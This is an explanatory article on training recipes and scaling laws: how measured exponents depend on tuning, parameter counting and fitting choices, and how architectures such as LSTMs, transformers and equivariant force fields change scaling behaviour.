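# Dependence of deep learning science on standard, human-chosen training recipes

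## Training recipes, regularities and the question of transfer

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer fits a neural network to a large body of examples. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. The training recipe is everything that turns data and compute (the arithmetic operations a training run performs) into a trained model. It consists of the network's architecture, the optimizer that adjusts the parameters, the hyperparameters, the data mixture, the objective and the schedule.

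A regularity is a pattern that recurs across the many networks researchers have trained. For instance, error falls along a smooth curve as networks grow, and networks tend to learn simple solutions rather than complicated ones. The best-known regularities are the scaling laws, which relate a network's error to its size, its data and its compute. Developers and investors rely on these laws when they plan large training runs, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that they are empirical and may break down at levels of compute or data beyond current experience.

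Most of the measurements come from a narrow family of human-chosen recipes, in which transformers are trained with the Adam optimizer or a close relative, largely on web text. Whether the patterns hold across deep learning or only within this family now matters in practice, because AI agents have begun to write recipes. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a search in which no human picked the trials, but the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as structurally new as the transformer was when it was introduced.

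### The parts of a recipe

The architecture determines which computations the network performs and in what order. Most large language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers, where each position in a text draws information from earlier positions, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The data mixture determines which texts the network is trained on and in what proportions. A tokenizer cuts those texts into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The objective is the quantity that training minimizes, which for language models is the error in predicting the next token. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose rather than ones learned in training, such as the number of layers, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the batch size (how much data the network processes per adjustment). The schedule determines how such settings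 change during training. The learning rate usually rises at the start, when large networks are easily destabilized, and falls towards the end.

The model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, an open language model for research on scaling, gives its full training recipe. The network is a transformer with 33 layers and 6.7 billion parameters. It is trained on about 7 billion tokens of web text, computer code and mathematical writing, with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Training takes 53,131 steps; the learning rate rises linearly over the first tenth of them and falls to zero over the last fifth. The optimizer is a variant of Adam that fixes the overall size of each weight matrix, a block of parameters that multiplies the signals passing through a layer. Most recipes include weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, but Marin left it out because fixing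 the size makes it redundant. Parts of a recipe often depend on each other in this way, which makes it hard to change one while holding the rest equal.

Optimizers differ in how they use the error to adjust a model's parameters. Gradient descent, the simplest, calculates how the error on the current batch would change if each parameter moved slightly. These slopes form the gradient, and the method moves each parameter downhill by its slope times a shared learning rate. This works badly when some parameters have much larger gradients than others. Adam therefore keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so that all parameters move by similar amounts. AdamW, long the standard version for language models, adds weight decay, which shrinks the weights separately from the gradient-based update. Muon works on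 a whole weight matrix at once. It accumulates recent gradients into a matrix, whose singular values measure how strongly it acts along different directions. Muon sets all these values to approximately one and steps along the result. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) explains that the update then has the same size along every singular direction, so a direction with very small gradients gets as large a step as the dominant one.

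Muon applies only to matrices in the interior of the network, so recipes that use it keep AdamW for the remainder. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used Muon for most of the model and AdamW for the rest, including the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimizers, still describes AdamW as the reference for most language-model training.

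### Loss, exponents and coefficients

Loss is the number that the objective assigns to a model's errors. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all tokens in a text. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, and 1.39 if the model gave it a probability of one quarter. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over the 128,256 tokens of Marin's vocabulary would have a loss of 11.8.

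A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size, data or compute. The most widely used one is

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and L is the loss that the recipe reaches with them. The formula comes from work of 2020 to 2022: *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted power laws to language models, and Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, arrived at the version above.

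The other five symbols are constants that researchers fit to the results of finished training runs. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of text, the inherent unpredictability that exists because a sentence can continue in more than one way. The term A/N^α is the loss added by the network's limited size, which even perfect training would not remove. The term B/D^β is the further loss added by training on a limited number of tokens for a limited number of steps.

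A and B are coefficients, so halving A halves the first term at every model size. The exponents α and β set how fast each term shrinks. Doubling N divides the first term by 2^α, which is about 1.27 for the 2022 fit's α of 0.34.

Forecasts usually concern compute, and the formula reduces to compute in two steps. Training costs roughly C = 6ND operations, because running the network forward takes about two operations per parameter per token and computing the gradient takes about four more. With C fixed, a larger network leaves room for fewer tokens, and some split between the two gives the lowest loss. At that split N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Both shortfalls then shrink at the same rate, and the law becomes

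L(C) = K/C^γ + E, with γ = αβ/(α+β)

Here K is a single coefficient and γ is a single exponent. The reducible loss is the part of the loss above E. It forms a straight line on a log-log plot against compute, where γ determines the line's steepness and K determines its height.

Since E depends on the text, comparing recipes requires the same held-out text (text the models did not train on) and the same way of splitting it into tokens. Otherwise a recipe could look better only because its text was easier to predict.

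### What the loss leaves open

Two models can have the same loss on their training data and still be different functions. For example, suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. If its only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and a correct answer of 5, infinitely many pairs of weights fit. Gradient descent, starting with both weights at zero, moves the second weight twice as fast as the first because its input is twice as large, and ends at weights of 1 and 2. Adam evens out the steps, so both weights move at the same speed and end at 5/3. Both solutions have zero training loss, but on inputs 1 and 0, gradient descent's solution gives 1 and Adam's gives 1.67.

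A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Architecture contributes to it, as do explicit penalties, such as those on large weights. The part that comes from the optimizer, which is the only thing that differs in the two-weight example, is called implicit bias. Real networks have billions of weights and therefore many more ways to fit the same data, so some inductive bias must determine which solution they reach.

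### Four degrees of failure

If an AI system invents a training recipe unlike any on which researchers measured the regularities, those regularities may hold fully, partly or not at all. A scaling law, for example, can fail slightly or completely, and the consequences for anyone relying on it depend on how badly it fails.

The mildest failure is a change in the coefficient K alone. It is naturally measured by the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old recipe needs to match the new one at a given scale. Under the definition in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an innovation that halves the compute needed to reach a certain loss has a gain of 2. If γ is the same for both recipes, setting their reducible losses equal gives a gain of (K_old/K_new)^(1/γ), which does not depend on the amount of compute. A coefficient change that gives a 2x gain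 on a small experimental model therefore gives a 2x gain on the largest models too, and a forecaster who knows the old curve only has to shift it. The corresponding difference in loss can be tiny. With γ at 0.05, doubling the compute lowers the reducible loss by only 3.4%.

A change in the exponent, by contrast, produces a compute-equivalent gain that grows with compute. Suppose two recipes reach the same reducible loss at compute C0, and the exponent is 0.05 for the old recipe and 0.06 for the new one. With k times C0, the new recipe's reducible loss falls by a factor of k^0.06. The old recipe needs m times C0 for the same reduction, where m^0.05 = k^0.06, so m = k^1.2. The compute-equivalent gain is m/k, or k^0.2.

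| Compute, as a multiple of C0 | Reducible loss, exponent 0.05 | Reducible loss, exponent 0.06 | Gain from the higher exponent | Gain from a 2x coefficient change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1x | 2x |
| 10 | 89% | 87% | 1.6x | 2x |
| 1,000 | 71% | 66% | 4x | 2x |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 44% | 16x | 2x |

*Worked example. The loss columns give the percentage of the reducible loss at C0 that remains when each recipe has the stated compute.*

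Over a tenfold range of compute, the higher exponent helps less than an ordinary 2x improvement, and an experimenter who tested no further could easily mistake it for a small change in the coefficient. Below C0 the advantage reverses. At a thousandth of C0, the old recipe needs only a quarter of the new one's compute to match it, so a small test would reject a recipe that is better at scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* calls such advances "compute-dependent", including those that do harm at low compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function of compute, which lets it vary with scale. They count from the old recipe's budget, which changes k^0.2 to k^(1/6) and gives about 3x and 10x in the last two rows, but the gain still grows as a power of compute.

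The power law still holds under both of these failures, so a set of small runs with the new recipe would be enough to fit new constants. If the form of the law fails, refitting the constants won't help. The curve might flatten well above E, bend downwards at some scale, or fall faster than any power of compute. A straight line through the small runs would then give wrong predictions at larger scales, however well it fitted those runs. The compute-equivalent gain may not exist either, because if the old recipe levels off at a higher loss than the new one reaches, no amount of compute lets it catch up. The form could plausibly fail, since the standard formula already fails outside the conditions for which researchers built it. With almost no data, it predicts a loss that grows without limit, whereas a real model's loss starts near that of random guessing. For a fixed amount of data, it predicts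 that larger networks always do better, although a network far too large for its data can memorize them and do worse on new text.

In the remaining case, the loss falls as forecast but no longer predicts the same abilities or behavior. Loss is an average over every token in a text, so two models can have the same loss even if one is better at computer code and the other at recalling names. Forecasters often predict loss from compute and then test scores from loss. The second step relies on a relationship observed in existing models, and a recipe with a different inductive bias could break it. Predictions of behavior are even more vulnerable, because much of what people want to know about a model concerns situations that its training text did not cover. The two solutions in the two-weight example gave different outputs on an unfamiliar input of this kind.

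This last failure can happen without the others. A new recipe could reproduce the old coefficient and exponent exactly, so that every loss forecast was correct, and still produce a model that acts differently from its predecessors. Researchers would have to test the model's abilities and behavior directly to find the difference, because measuring the loss more carefully would not reveal it.

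## How the recipe enters a measured scaling law

Researchers estimate a scaling exponent from a set of finished training runs, so the estimate depends on how they set up those runs as well as on the recipe they are studying. An error that changes every measurement by the same factor changes the coefficient, while an error that is larger for small networks than for large ones changes the exponent. Errors of the second kind are common because most training settings suit some network sizes better than others.

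### From training runs to a fitted curve

Measuring a scaling law starts with a family of networks, usually smaller and larger versions of one design. The formula describes each network only by its parameter count N, although networks with the same N can be deep and narrow or shallow and wide. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026), networks of 20 million parameters had a validation loss of 1.29 with one layer, 1.09 with four and 1.06 with 24. The loss barely changed between 10 and 48 layers. If the small networks in a family are too shallow and the large ones are not, the benefit of depth looks like a benefit of size, and the fitted α is too high.

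The next choice is how much text to train each network on. Many studies keep a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, which is a sensible way to train one good model but a poor way to estimate a law. With D = kN, the size and data terms shrink together. If α and β are equal, the formula collapses to

L = (A + B/k^α)/N^α + E

and the runs determine only the sum in brackets, not A and B separately. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, tested whether 24 published grids had enough variety in this ratio, and 13 failed. They also trained about 1,900 small models. Laws fitted to grids that varied N and D independently predicted held-out runs better than laws fitted along a set of fixed ratios in 97.3% of comparisons. Most of the failing grids missed the threshold by less than a factor of four, so they blur the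 split between size and data without making the whole fit useless.

The choice of hyperparameters can also change the measured exponent. The best learning rate and batch size change with network size, so using one setting for every network hurts some sizes more than others. Suppose a recipe's true compute exponent is 0.05, and poor tuning raises the reducible loss by 7% at the smallest budget but has no effect at a budget a thousand times larger. A power law fitted to those two points has an exponent of 0.06. Tuning each size separately does not fully solve the problem. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) reports that sweeping the learning rate gave less stable fits than fixing it, perhaps because the best value on a short list misses the true optimum by a different amount for each model.

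Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to fit a scaling law to their training runs. The envelope method tracks each network's loss during training and finds the size with the lowest loss at each level of compute. The fixed-budget method trains several sizes at each of a few compute budgets, fits a parabola to the losses at each budget, and takes its lowest point as the best size. The full-formula method fits A, B, E, α and β to all the runs at once. All three methods yield an allocation exponent, a, such that the best model size N grows with compute C as C^a. Under the standard formula, a equals β/(α+β). Researchers then extrapolate the law, often to budgets hundreds of times larger than any in the grid, where a small error in the fitted slope becomes a large error in the prediction.

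### The Kaplan–Chinchilla disagreement

The two best-known studies of language-model scaling found different values of a. In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan and colleagues, concluded that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.50, in work now known as Chinchilla after the model they trained to test it. For a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan's exponents call for a network 155 times larger and 6.5 times more text, whereas Chinchilla's call for 32 times more of both. Kaplan's law influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models. The Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter, outperformed larger models trained with similar compute.

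Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the gap. Kaplan's team had used one very long schedule for every run, so the learning rate had hardly fallen by the time a short run ended. Two groups tested this explanation in 2024, and both found that it accounted for little of the gap.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2020 experiment and corrected it in stages, using over 900 training runs and networks of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first tried to reproduce the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan's team had measured before adjusting for batch size, which lowered it to 0.73.

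| Setup | a on OpenWebText2 | a on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 setup | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warmup shortened for small networks | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimizer settings tuned by size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

*Allocation exponents from Porian and colleagues on two collections of web text. Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row drops the decay.*

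Whether to count the last layer is an accounting choice. This layer turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and Kaplan's team did not include it in their totals. This leaves out roughly 10% of the compute of the larger networks and 90% of that of the smallest, which changes the slope of the fitted line.

The other corrections concern training itself. The 2020 warmup, during which the learning rate rises, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of network size. For the smallest networks, that was at least as long as an ideal run. Very small networks therefore did best at low compute budgets because they could get through the warmup, which made the best size appear to grow quickly as budgets rose. Porian and colleagues gave each network as many warmup tokens as it had parameters. The fixed batch of about half a million tokens also hurt small networks, which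 got only a few hundred updates. Hoffmann and colleagues had expected matching the learning rate decay to each run to matter, but this correction moved the exponent by only 0.03. The setup that reproduced their result used a constant learning rate.

Kaplan's team had excluded embedding parameters, the tables that link tokens to the numbers inside the network. These make up about half of a network that has 10 million other parameters, but a negligible share of a very large one. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) rewrote Chinchilla's fitted law without the embeddings and simulated networks across the range of sizes in Kaplan's study. The rewritten law is not a power law, but fitting one to the simulated results gives an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants are used. Pearce and Song then trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million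 parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with every parameter counted and 0.74 with the embeddings left out.

The two explanations agree on the counting issue but give it different weight. Pearce and Song explain the adjusted figure of 0.73 and do not identify the warmup problem. Porian and colleagues, using about a thousand times more compute, explain the raw 0.88. In their results, counting the last layer explains between two fifths and half of the total drop, and training settings that suited large networks better than small ones account for nearly all the rest.

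The compute exponent γ also differed. Kaplan's team reported that loss falls as C^-0.057, while Chinchilla's law implies an exponent of 0.178. Pearce and Song attribute this threefold gap to the 2020 study's exclusion of embeddings, its small networks, and the lack of an irreducible loss E in its formula. Real loss curves flatten as they approach E, and a power law without that constant can only match the flattening with a gentler slope.

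### Refitting Chinchilla

Chinchilla's own constants also needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from a published figure, reading each network's size and compute from a point's position and its loss from the point's color. When they repeated the full-formula fit, the data exponent β came out at 0.37 instead of the published 0.28, while α hardly changed.

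The main cause was that the fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which, with its settings, made it stop before reaching the best fit. Hoffmann's team later confirmed this. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also added error, inflating the data term by about 13% for a typical training set of 100 billion tokens.

Correcting the curve fitting, without changing any training runs, raised the allocation exponent from 0.45 to 0.51 and lowered the recommended ratio at Chinchilla's scale from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20. The new ratio agrees with the envelope and fixed-budget methods in the original paper, and with how Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla. The correction also raised γ from 0.155 to 0.178, a 15% increase that would be an important discovery if it came from a new recipe.

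The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has proved more robust than the individual constants. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) show that the original paper supports three different parameter counts for its networks, which differ by up to 15.2%, and that all three lead to about the same ratio. They also altered the counts deliberately. Multiplying every count by the same number changed A but barely changed α. Adding a constant to every count had a larger effect on α, which moved from 0.199 to 0.481 as the constant went from about minus 40 million to plus 40 million. Forty million is nearly the full parameter count of the smallest network in the study but a tiny fraction of the largest network's count.

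### Shape, schedule and fitting method

McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Gemstones*, tested how much such choices matter. Earlier studies had mostly used a fixed ratio of width to depth. The Gemstones are 22 networks with 50 million to 2 billion parameters and 3 to 80 layers, each trained on 350 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. McLeish and colleagues also trained every network at half that rate, and made another set of models by lowering the rate to zero at the end of training.

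| Runs in the fit | a, envelope method | a, full-formula method |
|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| First 100 billion tokens only | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| After 120 billion tokens only | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Learning rate lowered to zero | 0.60 | 0.70 |

*Allocation exponents from McLeish and colleagues, with embedding parameters counted. Their envelope method is a variant designed for networks of varied shape.*

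On identical checkpoints, the two methods give exponents that differ by 0.24, about the same as the gap between Kaplan and Chinchilla. The learning-rate schedule affects the exponent only under the envelope method. The runs that halve the learning rate or lower it to zero cover only about the first 100 billion tokens, so the fair baseline for them under that method is 0.50. Lowering the rate to zero adds 0.10 to this baseline, and halving it adds almost nothing. The exponent also depends on which networks are included. When McLeish and colleagues refitted Chinchilla's data with only five of its networks, which meets a published rule of thumb for the minimum, the exponent rose from 0.51 to 0.61.

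One reason for this instability is that loss changes very little around the best split between parameters and data, so the runs do not locate that split precisely. This also means that missing it wastes fairly little compute. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the fixed-budget method to published runs from Meta's Llama 3. The method overstated the best number of tokens by about 60%, but training on that many would have wasted only 6.5% of the compute. They trace such errors to loss curves that are not true parabolas and to grids of model sizes that are not centered on the best one. If the grid is off by the same factor at every budget, only the scaling law's coefficient is wrong, but if that factor changes as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too.

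Forecasts of the loss itself are less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs, fitted the full formula in the standard way, and searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest training budget, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. A more thorough search for the best fit would remove some of that spread, but not all of it. On synthetic data, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. By comparison, raising the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06 gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 3x over the same range.

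The choice of formula adds to the uncertainty. *Skaling* (2026) tests a version with an extra exponent that couples the size and data terms. When both were fitted to an L-shaped subset of one public grid, this version had about a sixth of the standard formula's error at the farthest test points, but the two did about equally well there when fitted to the full grid.

### Evidence for a changed exponent

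If a team tunes an old recipe only on small networks, it will perform worse than it could on large ones. A new recipe whose settings happen to suit every size will then seem to have a better exponent, even if the two scale identically when both are well tuned. Poor tuning can also hurt small networks more than large ones. In experiments by Porian and colleagues, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest compute budgets but made little difference at the largest. Some recipe changes, however, may alter the exponent itself. In the same experiments, learning-rate decay helped more as compute grew, and it appeared to make the loss fall faster.

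To tell these cases apart, researchers have to tune both recipes equally well at several sizes, and count parameters and compute in the same way for both. The tuning takes a lot of compute. The hyperparameter sweep by Porian and colleagues used more than either of the two scaling experiments it served, although they judged in hindsight that less than a tenth of it would have been enough. Researchers also have to use the same well-spread grid and the same formula for both recipes, since separate fits for each optimizer, for example, have proved unstable.

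The remaining safeguard is to predict the loss of larger runs that were not used in the fit. Porian and colleagues trained one 901-million-parameter network with about three times the compute of their largest fitted budget, and its loss fell on the predicted curve. This is good evidence that their law holds a little beyond its fitted range, but a threefold increase in compute could hardly distinguish an exponent of 0.05 from one of 0.06, because the reducible losses they predict would differ by only 1.1%. The held-out runs therefore have to be much larger than the fitted ones, and researchers need them for both the old and new recipes.

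## What held and what changed when architectures and training methods changed

Standard recipes have changed several times since researchers began to measure scaling curves, and researchers took measurements before and after some of those changes. Transformers displaced earlier networks in language modeling, and developers later added reinforcement learning as a large second stage of training. People designed these changes, so they are an imperfect guide to what an AI system might invent, but they show which regularities have changed when the recipe did.

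### Power laws before transformers

Researchers found power laws in deep learning before the transformer became dominant. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured how error falls as training data grows in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. Most of their models were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a fixed-size memory. The most common kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory) network. For each amount of data, they searched for the model size with the lowest error. In every domain, error fell as a power law in the amount of data, with exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35.

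The exponent depended on the domain and hardly at all on the network. In word-level language modeling, LSTMs and recurrent highway networks had the same exponent, 0.0656, to within 1%, despite their quite different internal structures. Two dissimilar speech recognizers had the same exponent, 0.299, to within 0.7%. Training character-level models with Adam instead of plain gradient descent changed the exponent only from 0.0936 to 0.0954 and lowered the error by about 5%. However, the Adam models needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters for the same data.

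The choice of error measure affected the exponent more. For the same image classifiers, the exponent was 0.309 when only the network's first guess counted and 0.488 when a correct answer anywhere in its first five guesses counted.

Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent, so they concluded that people or automated systems could search for architectures on small datasets and expect the same relative gains on large ones. That conclusion holds only if exponents stay fixed.

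Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, found a similar result for machine translation, using up to 512 million English–German sentence pairs. They compared three networks of about 300 million parameters. The first was a standard translation transformer, with an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. The second replaced the decoder with an LSTM, and the third was a decoder-only transformer like those in today's language models. A single data exponent of 0.285 fitted all three. When data is the bottleneck, the fitted coefficients imply that the LSTM hybrid needs about 8% more data to match the standard transformer. Bansal and colleagues imposed the shared exponent and checked that the curves fitted well, so they could have missed small differences between the networks' exponents.

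Filtering the training text or adding random errors to it also left the exponent almost unchanged. The exception was back-translation, in which a second model produces the English side of each pair from real German sentences. Training on these pairs lowered the exponent from about 0.28 to about 0.19.

Both studies measured loss against data, so neither rules out a change in the compute exponent γ, which also depends on the exponent for network size. Two architectures could therefore improve at the same rate with extra data but at different rates with extra compute.

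### Ten architectures at several sizes

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained about 100 networks of ten designs, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and fitted a line to each design's loss against its compute. The plain transformer had the steepest line, with a slope of 0.54. Several close variants had slopes of 0.43 to 0.50, while designs that replaced or approximated attention had slopes of 0.25 to 0.32.

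These slopes are not estimates of γ, because networks of every size trained for the same number of steps. All the designs shared one optimizer and one learning-rate schedule, so some of the spread may reflect tuning that suited the plain transformer best. Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled the largest of their Switch Transformers poorly.

One of the designs, the Evolved Transformer, came from an automated architecture search. Its loss was slightly lower than the plain transformer's at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but higher at the largest size (1.55 against 1.49), even though it used slightly more compute per pass. A search that tested only the smallest networks would have picked the Evolved Transformer over the plain transformer, despite its worse result at the largest size.

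The experiments also show that models with equal loss can differ in ability. The MLP-Mixer combines information from different positions using the same weights for every text, whereas attention calculates new weights for each text. With 2.9 billion parameters, the Mixer reached a pretraining loss of 1.61, the same as a plain transformer with 738 million. After further training on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the Mixer scored 57 and the transformer 86. A prediction based on the relation between loss and test scores in transformers would have overestimated the Mixer's score by almost 30 points.

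### From LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach and colleagues measured compute exponents for LSTMs and for transformers, which have largely replaced them in language modeling. They trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each family. They trained both a modern version of the transformer and an old-style version without four improvements made since 2017 to the activation function, the normalization, the encoding of word positions and the learning-rate schedule.

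With an irreducible loss of 1.9 subtracted, the exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the old-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to come within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to come within 2.5. The two transformers differed far less, and their exponents imply that the modern one's compute-equivalent gain over the old-style one would less than double if compute increased a millionfold.

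Improvements within the transformer family also had a smaller combined effect than their separate effects suggested. The gains from the four changes multiplied to 3.55x when each was reversed separately, but the total gain was only 1.33x when all four were reversed together. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that modern components suit each other, so swapping one for an older part does more damage than the older part did in its original setting. Measuring gains by removing single components can therefore exaggerate what a whole recipe contributes.

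They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a 2023 training budget, where the total gain over an LSTM came to about 3,360x. Three factors multiply to give it:

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352x | Yes |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's rule | 3.7x | Yes |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6x | No |

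*Gains from Gundlach and colleagues. The first two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply.*

The 3.7x figure is a calculation that assumes developers followed each sizing rule and uses Chinchilla's published constants, not the corrected ones. The 352x figure comes from extending fitted lines to tens of thousands of times the compute of the largest training runs. At 2017 budgets, the same lines give about 77x, reasonably close to the 60x that *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes to the transformer.

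To test how much the total gain depends on the exponents, Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%, a change of less than 0.007. With the coefficients fixed, the total gain ranged from 17x to 2,160,000x. This range overstates the uncertainty, because changing the exponent alone also changes the predicted loss at budgets where they had measured it. When they held the loss at 10^16 operations to its measured value, the gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x.

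Even the narrower range spans a factor of 74, so 3,360x is only a rough estimate of the gain. It is too imprecise to confirm or refute the historical estimate of 22,000x, which lies inside the range. The conclusion that most of the gain depends on scale is more robust. If the other improvements stay at 2.6x, the two scale-dependent changes account for roughly 85% to 91% of the total gain, in log terms, across the narrower range.

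This test assumes that the exponents differ, but the difference could partly reflect how the LSTMs were trained. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that a thorough search for settings at every size might improve the LSTM's curve. Their LSTMs also learned from stretches of 32 tokens, while the transformers could use sequences of 128. However, they cite earlier work on speech in which transformers also scaled more steeply than LSTMs, which makes it less likely that this setup explains the whole difference.

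### Why measured progress depends on the reference recipe

If a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline recipe. Suppose developers train mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, on a larger budget every year without changing the recipe. Gundlach and colleagues credit such models with a constant 2x gain over dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token, so measured progress against that baseline is zero. Against LSTMs, the same models' gain grows by about 63% a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as the budget increases.

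Larger budgets would be producing all the growth in the second series, and the growth would stop if budgets stopped growing. Someone who measured only that series might wrongly conclude that researchers were discovering better algorithms every year and would continue to do so. A historical rate of progress therefore needs a stated baseline before anyone can extrapolate it, and a rate measured from an obsolete recipe is little help in predicting how much the next recipe will improve on current ones.

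The gain also depends on how much compute is used for training. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress could be as low as about 20x at 10^16 operations, compared with thousands of times at the amount of compute used in 2023. A laboratory that could run only small experiments would have seen little of the transformer's eventual advantage.

### Physical symmetry in force fields

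The largest exponent differences come from chemistry. A neural force field takes the types and positions of the atoms in a molecule and predicts the molecule's energy and the force on each atom. Rotating the molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces by the same angle. A network can learn this rule from examples, or its designers can build it in so that every prediction satisfies it, a property called equivariance.

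Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, compared four architectures, training each network for one pass over 34 million samples. They chose depth and other settings at about a million parameters, using published values for the most compute-intensive design, and then widened each network until it filled the memory of one GPU.

| Architecture | Treatment of rotation | α (size) | β (data) | γ (compute) |
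|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | Learned from examples | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.142 |
| EGNN | Built in through vectors | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | Built in through distances and angles | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.255 |
| eSEN | Built in through higher-order geometric features | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.403 |

*Exponents from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh. They fitted the compute exponent separately from the other two.*

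Ten times as much compute cuts the unconstrained network's error by 28% and eSEN's by 60%. The compute exponents agree closely with those implied by α and β, so they are unlikely to be an accident of the fit. The fitted curves for GemNet-OC and eSEN cross at about 12 × 10^15 operations. GemNet-OC has the lower error below that point and eSEN has the lower error above it, so the better design depends on the amount of compute even between two networks that both build in the symmetry.

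Training the network to respect the symmetry did not have the same effect as building the symmetry into the architecture. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the unconstrained network with an extra penalty for wrong answers on five rotated copies of each molecule. The data exponent rose slightly, the size exponent fell, and the compute exponent stayed the same. Each step took six times as much compute because of the extra copies, so the penalty only increased the compute needed to reach a given loss.

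However, the four networks differ in more than symmetry; GemNet-OC, for example, processes groups of up to four atoms at once. A cleaner comparison within eSEN supports the same conclusion, because raising the order of its geometric features from 2 to 4 also raised the compute exponent. The effect may still depend on the task, because Brehmer and colleagues, whom Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite, found a larger size exponent for unconstrained networks on a different geometric problem.

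In all four designs, the best network size and the best amount of data each grew roughly as the square root of compute, as in Chinchilla's law for language models. A rule for dividing compute can therefore stay the same across designs even when the rate of improvement nearly triples.

Language has no exact symmetry of this kind, but it has structure that an architecture might match. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) describes experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues in which convolutional networks improved faster than transformers on artificial languages with nested phrases. A convolutional network combines neighboring tokens first and larger groups later, which suits how those languages build phrases.

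### Recent changes to the transformer

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report a higher scaling exponent on ordinary web text. Their best recipe trains a transformer with few layers at first and adds more partway through. They reason that networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, so extra depth helps more near the end of training. They fitted a separate compute-optimal recipe for each architecture to rule out poor tuning as the cause.

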